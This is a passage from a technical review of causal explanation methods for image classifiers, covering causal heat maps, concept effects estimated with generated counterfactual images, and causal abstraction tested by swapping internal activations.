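$$\beta_k = a\,\alpha_k^{(P)} + b\,\alpha_k^{(Q)},$$

where $\alpha_k^{(P)}$ and $\alpha_k^{(Q)}$ are the Grad-CAM weights for the two classes, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for every activation map. Apart from the normalisation, CausalCAM is a new mixture of two ordinary Grad-CAM calculations. The mixture may point to a better region, but it contains nothing about how the network would respond to a large change.

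Suppose an activation $w$ that detects water equals 1 for a photograph. One network's score for "spoonbill" is $w$, and another's is the larger of $w$ and 0.9. If the networks are otherwise the same, both scores equal 1 and increase at the same rate when $w$ increases, so CausalCAM produces identical maps for them. But removing the water lowers the first score to 0 and the second only to 0.9, a difference that no way of adding and subtracting the maps could reveal.

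*SUNY* (2023) keeps the heat map but replaces the gradients with interventions. It treats either a region of the image or a filter in the network as a possible cause, intervenes on it, and uses the change in the class probability as a weight for combining the activation maps. The result still depends on how the region or filter is removed, but each weight reflects a measured change in the network's output. Similarly, only the masking tests that follow CausalCAM justify calling its regions causal, and those tests show that a region is sufficient without identifying the visual factor in it.

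### Training with the context held in balance

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventional training for image recognition*, use causal theory to train a better network, not to explain an existing one. Their structural causal model has five variables: object, common sense, bias, context and label prediction. In a picture of a car on a desert highway, the highway is common-sense context and the desert is noise. They call these a "good" bias and a "bad" one. In their lecture slides, Prabhushankar and AlRegib write $X$ for the object's features, $C$ for the context and $Y$ for the label, and describe two routes between object and context:

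$$X - A - C \quad\text{(common sense)}, \qquad X - B - C \quad\text{(noisy context)}.$$

A saliency map divides each image into the parts that belong to $X$, $A$ and $B$. The training method then controls the observed context within each object class. Qin and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.95% for ResNet-34 and 0.70% for ResNet-50.

The usual way to control for context is Pearl's adjustment formula, which here averages the prediction for an object over all contexts, weighting each context by how common it is. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks*, illustrate the aim with a picture of a sheep in snow. A network that has learned to rely on grass fails on this picture, while one that relies on wool succeeds.

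Suppose a distant silhouette in the bird collection fits a spoonbill as well as it fits other birds, so only the background helps identify it. The probability of a spoonbill is 0.9 in a wetland and 0.1 on dry ground. Half of the pictures come from each place, so the adjusted probability is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ whatever the background. The adjustment protects a network from errors when birds appear in unusual places, but it discards a useful clue and should lower accuracy on pictures from the same collection.

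The gains on ImageNet are hard to interpret. Its test photographs resemble its training photographs, so a network that stopped using misleading backgrounds would not necessarily do better on them. The gains may have come from some other effect of the training. A more direct test would put the same cars in front of deserts and cities, and compare the network's outputs before and after the new training.

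The division into object and context is a further weakness. Prabhushankar and AlRegib say in their slides that saliency algorithms are biased towards objects, that the results require a well-centred object, and that the method is sensitive to the choice of saliency algorithm and network. For example, a map from network B would mark the water as the object and leave the bird in the context, so the adjustment would hold the wrong part of the image fixed. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) reports a related failure. A network with attention, a mechanism that learns which parts of an image to weight most, did worse than one without it on images outside the training distribution. The gap was wider when the training data contained rare combinations of object and context.

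Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, tried to adjust for unrecorded context when training a network to outline objects from images that had only class labels. If most pictures of horses also show riders, a network cannot easily learn where the horse ends and the person begins. In their graph, context affects both what appears in the image and, through an internal representation, the label. They approximate the unknown context by the average outline of each class, weight all classes equally in the adjustment formula, and repeat the process as the outlines improve.

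On a strong existing method, this raised the overlap between predicted and true outlines from 64.3% to 66.1% after three rounds, but a fourth round reduced it to 65.5%. Giving the network its own predicted outlines without the averages produced 64.0%, so the averages contributed to the improvement. But an average outline describes where horses usually appear in a photograph, which is only one part of what "context" normally means. The improvement therefore does not show that the adjustment removed the effect of riders, grass or fences.

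All these graphs describe how objects, contexts and labels occur together, and the adjustment is used to build a different network. Training a new network that ignores water does not explain why network B labelled a particular picture "spoonbill".

### Variables from activations

Other researchers fit a causal model to an existing network. Harradon and colleagues, who argued that an explanation should be a causal model over human concepts, take their variables from the network's activations. They train autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, on the activations of several layers. The training favours short codes that preserve the network's output and are recognisable to a person when displayed as pictures. Each part of the code becomes a candidate concept.

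Arrows can point only from earlier layers to later ones, because later layers can't affect earlier ones. To measure the strength of an arrow, Harradon and colleagues set a concept to zero, reconstruct the activations, and run the rest of the network. They fit a Bayesian network, a graph with a probability for each variable given its parents, to the results. They then rank the concepts by their effect on a class and display the most influential ones as regions of the photograph. They applied the method to networks that recognise birds and pedestrians.

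The interventions take place in the original network, so the measured effects are on that network's output, provided that the autoencoder reconstructs the activations well. Naming the concepts is harder, because a highlighted head is as ambiguous as the spoonbill's heat map, and a code learned without labels can mix several factors.

### Variables from people's labels

Sani and colleagues avoid the naming problem by asking people to label the features. Their data are a table with one row per image, listing the labelled features and the network's prediction. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm then learns the arrows of a causal graph by testing which variables become independent once others are known. It allows for common causes that nobody recorded. Sani and colleagues add the assumption that the prediction does not cause any of the features.

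| Learned link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| beak $\rightarrow$ prediction | The beak is a cause of the prediction |
| beak $\leftrightarrow$ prediction | An unrecorded common cause links them, and the beak is not a cause |
| beak $\circ\!\!\rightarrow$ prediction | The beak may be a cause, but the data do not settle it |

Suppose network A occasionally makes random mistakes. Water and its prediction are correlated, but they become independent once the beak is known, so FCI removes the link between them. This is the correct result, and nobody had to edit a picture to get it. The link from the beak stays undecided, because an unrecorded factor that affected both the beak and the prediction could produce the same data. FCI could settle it if the table contained two further variables that were independent of each other, both linked to the beak, and both irrelevant to the prediction once the beak was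 known. (The random mistakes matter. If the prediction always matched the beak exactly, the two columns would be identical, and the tests could not tell which of them separates the other from the water.)

Allowing for unrecorded causes is important with photographs. If a network responds to reeds that nobody labelled, a method that assumes no hidden causes would wrongly report water as a cause, whereas FCI can leave undetermined whether water is a cause. Sani and colleagues found on simulated images that their graphs could separate real causes of the prediction from features only correlated with it. They also applied the method to bird photographs and chest X-rays, but the true graphs for those are unknown, so the results can't be checked against them.

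*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) also uses labelled concepts, but it trains a second network to imitate the classifier. The second network estimates the concepts from the input and passes them through a structural causal model, which has to reproduce the classifier's prediction. Experts or a causal discovery algorithm supply the causal graph among the concepts beforehand, and training determines the functions along its arrows. On one image dataset and one tabular dataset, the second network matched the classifier's predictions more closely than other concept-based methods did. The classifier itself is unchanged, so explaining it does not reduce its accuracy.

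A causal model can agree closely with the original network on ordinary photographs and still be wrong about it. An imitation that behaved like network B would agree with network A on 900 of the 1,000 bird pictures but reverse the effects of beak and water. Here, the 100 exceptional pictures reveal the mistake. Without such exceptions, someone would have to change the beak in a picture and run both networks on the result to find the mistake.

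## Estimating the effect of a factor with generated images

A generative model, a network that produces images, may save an investigator from repainting the beak by hand in thousands of photographs. The investigator has the model produce each picture with and without the factor, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the outputs. The classifier's responses are real, but the generator made the pictures, so whether the comparison measures the beak's effect depends on what else the generator changed.

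### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal and colleagues define the **Causal Concept Effect**, or CaCE, of a factor $C_0$ on a classifier $f$ as the expected output when every image has the factor minus the expected output when no image has it:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f) = E_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - E_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)].$$

As before, $g$ is the process that turns factors into images, and water has an effect of 0 on network A and 1 on network B.

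To carry out the interventions, Goyal and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code $z$, and its decoder $G$ rebuilds the image from $z$, the factor's label $c$ and the class label $l$. Training also pushes the codes towards a known distribution, so a code drawn at random from that distribution should give a plausible new image. Because the decoder receives $c$ as a separate input, an investigator can change it and keep everything else:

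$$\text{Dec-CaCE} = E_z\big[f(G(z, 1, l)) - f(G(z, 0, l))\big].$$

A second version, EncDec-CaCE, starts from a real image. The encoder converts the image into a code, and the decoder uses the code to produce a copy with the opposite label for the factor. The investigator then compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the copy. This version can explain the classifier's output for a single photograph or for a group of photographs, such as those the classifier got wrong. Both versions need labels for the factor but not access to the classifier's internal units.

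### Tests with known effects

Goyal and colleagues tested the two versions on three collections in which software could change the factor exactly and so reveal the true effect:

- **Bars.** The classifier tells horizontal from vertical bars, and the factor is colour.
- **Digits.** The factor is again colour, with 13 possible values, and each handwritten digit has a typical colour.
- **Rooms.** The classifier tells bathrooms from showers, and the factor is a cut-out object pasted into the photograph, always at the same size and position. The team chose two similar rooms because classifiers ignored the object when the classes were easy to tell apart.

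They compared the results with two baselines that involve no intervention. One is the difference between the average outputs for images with and without the factor, which was 0.8 for water and network A. The other is TCAV, which finds a direction in the classifier's activations that separates images with the factor from images without it. The TCAV score is the share of images for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the class score.

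The table gives the average size of each method's error, calculated from the printed results for several versions of each collection. Each digit effect is the average change over ten classes, so it cannot exceed 0.2.

| Collection | True effects | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Difference in averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 0.00 to 0.58 | 0.025 | 0.210 | 0.358 | 0.560 |
| Digits | 0.058 to 0.094 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
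| Rooms | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.037 | 0.195 | 0.149 | 0.475 |

Dec-CaCE was the most accurate in all three collections. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red, colour had a true effect of 0.58. Dec-CaCE gave 0.59, while both baselines gave 1.00. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, because its score is a share of images, which need not equal the size of an effect. But TCAV also gave colour a score of 0.76 in a version where the classifier ignored colour.

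EncDec-CaCE was much less reliable. On the rooms, its average error was larger than that of the plain difference in averages. One likely reason is that it compares a real image $x$ with a generated one. If $\hat{x}$ is the decoder's copy of $x$ with the label unchanged and $\hat{x}'$ the copy with the label changed, then

$$f(x) - f(\hat{x}') = \big[f(x) - f(\hat{x})\big] + \big[f(\hat{x}) - f(\hat{x}')\big].$$

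The first bracket is the effect of passing the image through the autoencoder, which can add blur, for example. This effect is unrelated to the factor, and comparing the two copies with each other would remove it. Dec-CaCE already compares two generated images, so flaws they share tend to cancel.

These factors were easy for a generator to handle because the bars and digits each needed only a change of colour, and the object in the rooms never varied. For ordinary face photographs, Goyal and colleagues had no true effect to compare with their estimates. They trained a classifier to tell women from men on photographs in which 99% of the women and 1% of the men had blonde hair. Dec-CaCE estimated the effect of blonde hair at 0.585 and EncDec-CaCE at 0.513, against 0.523 from StarGAN, an image generator that produces realistic changes of hair colour. This agreement is encouraging, but both generators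 learned from photographs of celebrities and could make the same mistakes. The StarGAN estimate also comes from comparing real images with generated ones, so it could have the same weakness as EncDec-CaCE.

Goyal and colleagues recommend two checks for when the true effect is unknown. The first treats the class itself as the factor, which should have a large effect. On the digits, this effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second adds a meaningless random label, which should have an effect near 0. Its effect was 0.003. Failing either check suggests an estimate is wrong, but an estimate that passes both may still be wrong.

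### Learning the factors together with the generator

The Causal Concept Effect only covers factors that someone has thought of and labelled. O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, train a generator that also searches for the factors. Its input consists of two groups of independent random numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The numbers in $\alpha$ should affect the classifier's output $Y$, and those in $\beta$ should account for everything else in the images. Training looks for the generator $g$ that solves

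$$\arg\max_{g}\; I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(g(\alpha, \beta)),\, p(X)\big).$$

The first term is the mutual information between $\alpha$ and $Y$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. $D$ measures how closely the generated images match the distribution of real ones, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without $D$, the generator could produce images that change the output but are unlike real ones.

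Mutual information normally measures association. In the bird collection, the output of network A has one bit of uncertainty, because half the birds are spoonbills. Knowing whether there is water reduces this to 0.47 bits, so water and the output share 0.53 bits although water has no effect on network A. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore begin with a causal measure, called information flow, that uses interventions:

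$$I(\alpha \to Y) = \int p(\alpha) \int p(y \mid do(\alpha)) \log \frac{p(y \mid do(\alpha))}{\int p(\alpha')\, p(y \mid do(\alpha'))\, d\alpha'}\, dy\, d\alpha.$$

In their model, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ produce the image and the image produces the output. Nothing influences $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is independent of $\beta$, so there is no confounding and $p(y \mid do(\alpha)) = p(y \mid \alpha)$. Substituting this into the formula turns information flow into ordinary mutual information.

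They prefer this measure to an average effect because it captures any change in the distribution of the output. It can also measure the effect of several factors together. Suppose a network outputs "spoonbill" when an image contains a beak or water but not both, and each factor is present in half the images, independently of the other. Then neither factor alone gives any information about the output, but the two together give one bit.

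Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, objected to its causal language (NeurIPS, 2020). One insisted that a measure of statistical association can never measure causality. Two others found the causal argument trivial, because nothing in the graph influences $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The first objection is correct in general, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues accept that the causal reading depends on their model. But the result for $\alpha$ is still valid, because $\alpha$ is a generator input that anyone can set independently of $\beta$. The claim that changing $\alpha$ changes the output is therefore true of the combined system of generator and classifier.

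It is harder to tell which visual factor $\alpha$ represents. Locatello and colleagues proved that independent coordinates can mix several factors, and the mutual information term only separates factors that affect the classifier's output from those that do not. Träuble and colleagues showed that correlated data even favour such mixtures, so changing one number in $\alpha$ may add both a beak and the water that usually appears with it. This would change network A's output, and a viewer might name the factor "wetland". One of the NeurIPS reviewers complains that $\alpha$ is impossible to name in any case.

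The experiments used simple images. For a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, the generator had one number in $\alpha$ and seven in $\beta$. Changing $\alpha$ opened or closed the loops that distinguish the digits, while changing the numbers in $\beta$ altered features such as slant and stroke thickness without changing the classifier's output. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, replacing either of the two numbers in $\alpha$ with a random value lowered accuracy considerably, but replacing any number in $\beta$ hardly changed it. Another reviewer doubts that the method would work for a classifier that depends on many factors.

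The explanation also depends on $\lambda$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyse a classifier that responds only when two perpendicular measurements are both high. If $\lambda$ is small, both numbers in $\alpha$ line up with the diagonal direction that raises the two measurements together. As $\lambda$ grows, the two directions move apart because the generator must also reproduce the data. To choose the settings, the researchers first increase the size of $\beta$ until the match to the data stops improving. They then move numbers from $\beta$ to $\alpha$ one at a time, raising $\lambda$ to preserve the match, until the mutual information stops growing.

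### StylEx and its tests with people

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces StylEx, which finds many small factors in more realistic images. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generator trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Thousands of numbers in StyleGAN2, called style coordinates, control details of the picture, and some control a single recognisable detail. But a generator trained without the classifier may leave out the details on which the classifier relies. For example, an ordinary StyleGAN2 trained on retinal photographs produced only healthy eyes.

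StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the training. An encoder turns a real image into a code, and the generator rebuilds the image from this code and the classifier's output. One part of the loss penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the original and the rebuilt image. A search procedure, AttFind, then looks for useful coordinates:

1. Take images that the classifier does not assign to class $y$.
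2. Shift each style coordinate up and down in every image and record the change in the score for $y$.
3. Discard a coordinate if both directions raise the average score, and keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove the images in which this change had a large effect, and repeat the search on the rest.

The result can be a list of changes for the whole collection or for one photograph. For one leaf classified as sick, three changes that each had a small effect on their own together changed the classification to healthy.

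The first test with people checked whether they could recognise a coordinate from examples. Participants saw two animations of one coordinate changing in different pictures, then picked which of two further animations showed the same coordinate. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The comparison method, by Wu and colleagues, picks the coordinates of an ordinary StyleGAN2 that differ most in value between the classes. The last three columns show how often changing up to ten coordinates changed the classifier's answer.

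| Classifier | Recognised: StylEx | Recognised: Wu | Changed: StylEx | Changed: AttFind with ordinary StyleGAN2 | Changed: Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 78% | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 85% | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 92% | 91% | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 93% | 65% | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Species of wild cat | not tested | not tested | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
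| Retinal disease | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Including the classifier in training mattered little for faces but a lot for wild cats, leaves and retinas, where the relevant details are often small. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates rarely changed the classifier's answer, and it took 40 to change it in 94% of the images.

In the second test, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one StylEx coordinate, all the descriptions shared a word. Everyone used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. With the method of Wu and colleagues, fewer than half of the coordinates had a shared word.

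These tests show that people can recognise and name the changes, but not that each coordinate changes only the named factor. If a coordinate added glasses and slightly wrinkled the skin, participants would still call it "glasses", because they described only the most prominent change. Training with the classifier could also introduce patterns too faint for people to see, because the loss rewards the generator for reproducing whatever the classifier responds to. An investigator could check a proposed factor by adding it in another way, such as by photographing the same people with and without glasses.

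### Assuming a causal graph over the factors

When the factors affect one another, an investigator also has to decide which should change together. Parafita and Vitrià assume the causal graph over the factors is known. For each factor, they train a small network to predict its distribution from its direct causes. To explain one image, they set the chosen factor, keep the values of the factors that do not depend on it, and draw new values for those that do. An image generator then has to turn each list of values into a picture that otherwise resembles the original. The classifier's average output for these pictures estimates the effect of the change for this image.

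This differs slightly from a standard counterfactual, which first infers the noise behind the observed case and then keeps it. Parafita and Vitrià skip this inference because the noise in their model is only a method of drawing random values, and the choice of method could bias the result. In the sprinkler example, they would keep the season and the rain but redraw the wetness of the floor after the change.

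They found no image generator that was good enough. In two existing models for editing faces, picture quality fell as they changed more factors at once. These models also learned to avoid unrealistic pictures, which can work against an unusual intervention. If the intervention adds a moustache to a woman's face, for example, such a generator might leave it out or make the rest of the face more masculine. They argue that a suitable generator would have to accept any combination of factors that an intervention can produce, preserve only the factors outside the graph, and make realistic images.

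Parafita and Vitrià tested the method on 3D Shapes, a collection of 480,000 rendered scenes that contains every combination of six factors, so they could look up pictures instead of generating them. They trained a classifier to predict a hidden "type", which influenced the colour of the floor. They also discarded scenes that were too bright or too dark, which created a correlation between type and wall colour with no causal link. For one misclassified scene, they tried every value of each factor. Only a change in floor colour corrected the answer, so they identified floor colour as the cause of the error.

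Deep structural causal models supply the missing generator and infer the noise as well. Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference*, use two of them. DeepSCM, introduced by Pawlowski and colleagues in 2020, usually relies on a variational autoencoder. ImageCFGen, introduced by Dash and colleagues in 2022, relies on a generator trained against a second network. Both produce a counterfactual image by the formula

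$$x' = G(E(x, a),\, a'),$$

where $a$ is the list of factors in the original image $x$, and $a'$ is the list after an intervention and its consequences. The encoder $E$ infers everything about the image that $a$ leaves out, such as a person's handwriting style, and the generator $G$ combines this with the new factors.

Researchers can check such models with Morpho-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with software that measures and alters the thickness, brightness and slant of the strokes. They can invent a causal graph, for example one in which thicker strokes are brighter, and create images that follow it. According to Taylor-Melanson and colleagues, DeepSCM changed all three factors accurately in such tests.

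They also use the generator to turn an image classifier into a function of named factors:

$$\hat{f}(a) = E_z[f(G(z, a))] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(G(z_i, a)).$$

Averaging the classifier's output over images that share the factors $a$ but differ in everything else gives a function of $a$. Attribution methods for tabular data, such as Shapley values, then apply directly to factors such as thickness or slant. This function has the named inputs that Janzing and colleagues require, but the attributions describe the classifier and the generator together. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues average only four images for each combination of factor values, so chance differences in style can also affect the scores.

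### Total and direct effects of age

Whether an older face should also have grey hair depends on the question. The **total effect** of age lets hair colour follow age as it does in the world. A **direct effect** holds hair colour fixed at some value $h$:

$$\text{total} = E[Y \mid do(\text{old})] - E[Y \mid do(\text{young})],$$

$$\text{direct} = E[Y \mid do(\text{old}, \text{hair} = h)] - E[Y \mid do(\text{young}, \text{hair} = h)].$$

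Suppose old skin raises a network's score for "old" by 0.5 and grey hair raises it by another 0.3. If ageing turns the hair grey in 60% of people and no young person has grey hair, the direct effect of age is 0.5 and the total effect is $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.68$. In a population where everyone dyes their grey hair, the total effect would fall to 0.5, although the network would be the same. The total effect measures how the network's score would change if the person were older. Finding out whether the network uses skin or hair requires the direct effect and a separate intervention on hair colour.

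Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, allow both calculations. In place of an average difference, they use the **probability of sufficiency**, the probability that a change would have produced a new answer in a case where both the factor and the answer were different:

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{do(Z = z')} = \hat{y}' \;\big|\; Z = z,\, \hat{Y} = \hat{y}\big).$$

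They trained a classifier to label celebrity faces "young" or "old" and used StarGAN to edit the pictures. In their causal graph, age influences whether a person has grey hair or glasses. Among young people whom the classifier labelled "young", making them old was sufficient to change the label with probability 0.972 when hair and glasses changed with age. The probability was 0.966 when all the factors were treated as independent, which leaves hair and glasses unchanged.

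The choice mattered more for one photograph of a young woman. When StarGAN aged her face without adding grey hair or glasses, the classifier still labelled her "young". Adding either to the aged face changed the label to "old". The probability of sufficiency was therefore 0 with hair and glasses fixed. When they could change with age, it was 0.121, the probability that ageing would have given her grey hair, glasses or both.

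The accuracy of an estimated total effect depends on the causal graph used to compute it. Bjøru and colleagues built their graph by testing which labels in the data depended on one another and using a language model to decide the direction of the arrows. They also added constraints, such as no link between age and gender, although the two are correlated in the data. They acknowledge that an arrow from gender to smiling may reflect how the photographs were selected. Estimating a direct effect doesn't require knowing the arrows among the factors, but it requires a generator that can change one factor without changing the others, such as making a face older without turning the hair grey.

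### What the generator adds to the measurement

Let $I_1$ and $I_0$ be the correct images with and without the factor, and $\hat{I}_1$ and $\hat{I}_0$ the generated ones. The estimate then contains two unwanted terms:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{true effect} + E[f(\hat{I}_1) - f(I_1)] - E[f(\hat{I}_0) - f(I_0)].$$

These terms cancel if the generator's flaws change the classifier's output equally in both versions, but not if the generator also changes a correlated factor. Suppose a generator trained on the bird collection puts water in 90% of pictures with a beak and 10% of those without, as in the photographs. Adding the beak then raises the frequency of water by 0.8. For network B, which responds only to water, the beak would appear to have an effect of 0.8 although its true effect is 0. This is an automated fat-handed edit, and its estimate is no better than the plain difference in averages.

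Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder might produce cars when someone asks for bicycles. In the bird example, the code $z$ can prevent this kind of error if it records whether the picture has water, which helps the autoencoder reconstruct the 100 exceptional bird pictures. If every picture with a beak had water and no other picture did, the label would be enough to reconstruct both the beak and the water, and nothing in the training would separate the two. Bjøru and colleagues gave StarGAN labels for age and hair colour together, so that training would encourage it to keep them apart, and checked the results by eye.

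Some of Bjøru and colleagues' results suggest that StarGAN's edits had side effects. Adding stubble to photographs of young women whom a second classifier had labelled "unattractive" changed its answer to "attractive" in 13.9% of cases. The classifier may respond to stubble in this way, but StarGAN may also have changed the skin or the face. Such unintended changes are plausible because StarGAN has only two age labels, so it can make a child look older or a middle-aged face look younger even when the label stays at "young". Bjøru and colleagues warn that such a shift could change the classifier's answer for a borderline face and make an unrelated factor appear to be the cause.

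The same uncertainty affects comparisons with other methods. TCAV ranked arched eyebrows as the most helpful addition for an "attractive" label, with a score of 0.98 for men. In the generated images, adding them changed the label for 0.3% of the young men who lacked them, whereas removing them changed it for 21.4% of those who had them. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated factors distorted TCAV's scores. This explanation would fit TCAV's errors on the bars, but the true effects were not known for the faces, so StarGAN could also have caused the disagreement.

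A useful control is to redraw each picture with all its labels unchanged and run the classifier on the result. If the output changes, the generator is affecting it through something other than the factor. An investigator can then compare the edited picture with the redrawn one, as with the two copies from the autoencoder. People can also list every difference they see between the two pictures.

Better generators reduce some of these errors. When Goyal and colleagues replaced a simple encoder with a convolutional one, the estimates for the digits came 8% to 49% closer to the true effects. Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps, are another option. Bjøru and colleagues cite a causal method by Komanduri and colleagues (2024) that uses one. But greater realism does not help if the generator produces a spoonbill in water when the investigator asked only for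 the beak.

### Counterfactual images that the data do not determine

Even a generator that reproduced every photograph perfectly could give the wrong counterfactual for one person. Suppose 10% of young people and 60% of old people have grey hair, and age is the only recorded cause. If everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old, the probability that a dark-haired young person would be grey if old is $(0.6 - 0.1)/0.9 = 0.56$. If none of them would be, it is $0.6/0.9 = 0.67$. Both assumptions give the same frequencies of grey hair among young and old people, so neither photographs nor an experiment that assigned ages at random could distinguish them. The probability depends on how many people would be grey at both ages, and nobody observes the same person at both ages under otherwise identical conditions.

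Bjøru and colleagues report the range of values that fits the data and the graph. For the young woman's photograph, the probability that ageing would change the classifier's answer lay between 0.121 and 0.138. For the effect of make-up on the "attractive" label among young women, the range was 0.401 to 0.442. Methods that give a single number require a further assumption about the functions, such as that noise is added to the effect of the causes. The ranges include only the uncertainty about the factors, not possible errors in the graph or in StarGAN's pictures.

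The same problem applies to each of the many details in the picture that the graph leaves out. Suppose half of all portraits face left and half face right, whatever the person's age. If a person were older, their portrait would face the same way in one possible world and the opposite way in another. The photographs are the same in both worlds, so no generator can learn from them which is correct. If a network's output depends only on the direction of the face, the average effect of age is 0 in both worlds, but in the second world ageing changes the output for every portrait.

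In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved that images labelled with the factors, together with a known causal graph, do not determine how a given image would have looked with one factor changed, if the form of the functions in the causal model is unrestricted. Their method therefore offers a weaker guarantee. The user names the features that matter, such as hair colour, and the method generates images in which the probabilities of how those features change stay within the range that the data and the graph allow. The guarantee does not cover features that the user leaves out, so if the classifier responds to one of them, its output for the edited image may differ from its output for the true counterfactual image.

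## Testing whether a network implements a proposed causal model

An investigator can avoid generated images by copying part of the network's calculation for one photograph into its calculation for another. **Causal abstraction** uses such swaps to test a hypothesis about how the network reaches its output. The investigator proposes a small causal model over named factors, matches each variable to a part of the network, and checks whether intervening on a variable has the same result as intervening on its matching part. The network's computational graph is already a causal model, so a successful test means the small model correctly simplifies a larger one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the idea to language networks, using logic questions whose answers came from a known causal model.

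### Swapping internal states

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call the matching of variables to parts of the network an alignment. It assigns each variable $X$ of the proposed model a separate group of units and a function $\tau_X$ that translates the group's activations into a value of $X$. The proposed model $H$ is an abstraction of the network $L$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$ on the network,

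$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the model.

Nobody can try every intervention, so Geiger and colleagues use **interchange interventions**, which only set activations to values that real inputs produce. One picture is the base and another is the source:

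1. Run the network on the source picture and store the activations of the group matched to $X$.
2. Run the network on the base picture, but replace that group's activations with the stored ones and recalculate everything downstream.
3. In the proposed model, give $X$ the value it has for the source picture and take the inputs from the base picture.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The **interchange intervention accuracy** is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree:

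$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[L_{\text{swap}}(b_n, s_n) = H_{\text{swap}}(b_n, s_n)\big],$$

where $b_n$ and $s_n$ are the base and source pictures of the $n$-th pair.

### One network and two mappings

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a tiny network that has two true-or-false inputs. Let these be the shape $s$ of an object (1 for a square, 0 for a circle) and its colour $c$ (1 for red, 0 for blue). The proposed model outputs "yes" if the object is both square and red. The network computes

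$$h_1 = 0.94s - 0.34c, \qquad h_2 = 0.34s + 0.94c,$$

and outputs "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for a red square and at most 1.28 for the other three objects, so the network is always right.

The obvious mapping matches $h_1$ to shape and $h_2$ to colour. To test it, we replace the value of $h_1$ for the base image, a red circle, with its value for the source image. The table also shows a second mapping, which matches shape to a combination of both units.

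| Source | Proposed model | Sum after swapping $h_1$ | Sum after swapping the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | yes | 1.54 (no) | 1.88 (yes) |
| Blue square | yes | 1.88 (yes) | 1.88 (yes) |
| Red circle | no | 0.60 (no) | 0.60 (no) |
| Blue circle | no | 0.94 (no) | 0.60 (no) |

The first mapping fails for the red square, because $h_1$ also depends on colour. Over all 32 possible swaps, 16 for each unit, the first mapping is right 30 times, an accuracy of 0.94. Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, since a network that always output "no" would already score 0.75.

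The second mapping uses the coordinates

$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2,$$

which rotate the activations by 20 degrees and undo the mixing. Apart from rounding, $y_1$ equals the shape and $y_2$ the colour. All 32 swaps now agree with the proposed model, although the network is the same as before.

### Learning the rotation

In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, **distributed alignment search**, learns it. If $R$ is the rotation and $M$ selects the coordinates matched to one variable, the swap replaces the base activations with

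$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I - M)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + M\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

Training adjusts only $R$, with the network's weights fixed, until the outputs after the swaps match the proposed model's as often as possible. This allows a factor to be spread over hundreds of units and each unit to contribute to several factors. *Interpretability at Scale* introduced a version that also learns how many coordinates a variable needs, which otherwise takes a manual search. But the coordinates are always perpendicular, so a rotation cannot give every feature its own coordinate when a layer holds more features than dimensions, as in superposition.

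Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives two pairs of items and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. They found an alignment with 100% accuracy between the network and a model that first judges each pair and then compares the judgements. In a second experiment, a language model had to judge whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The alignment was again 100% accurate, but the apparent "implies" variable could be broken down into separate representations of the two words. Even with perfect accuracy, it can therefore be unclear whether the network has computed a relation or only stored what is needed to compute it later. The same could happen with a visual relation, such as two objects having the same colour.

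### Where an object's position is stored

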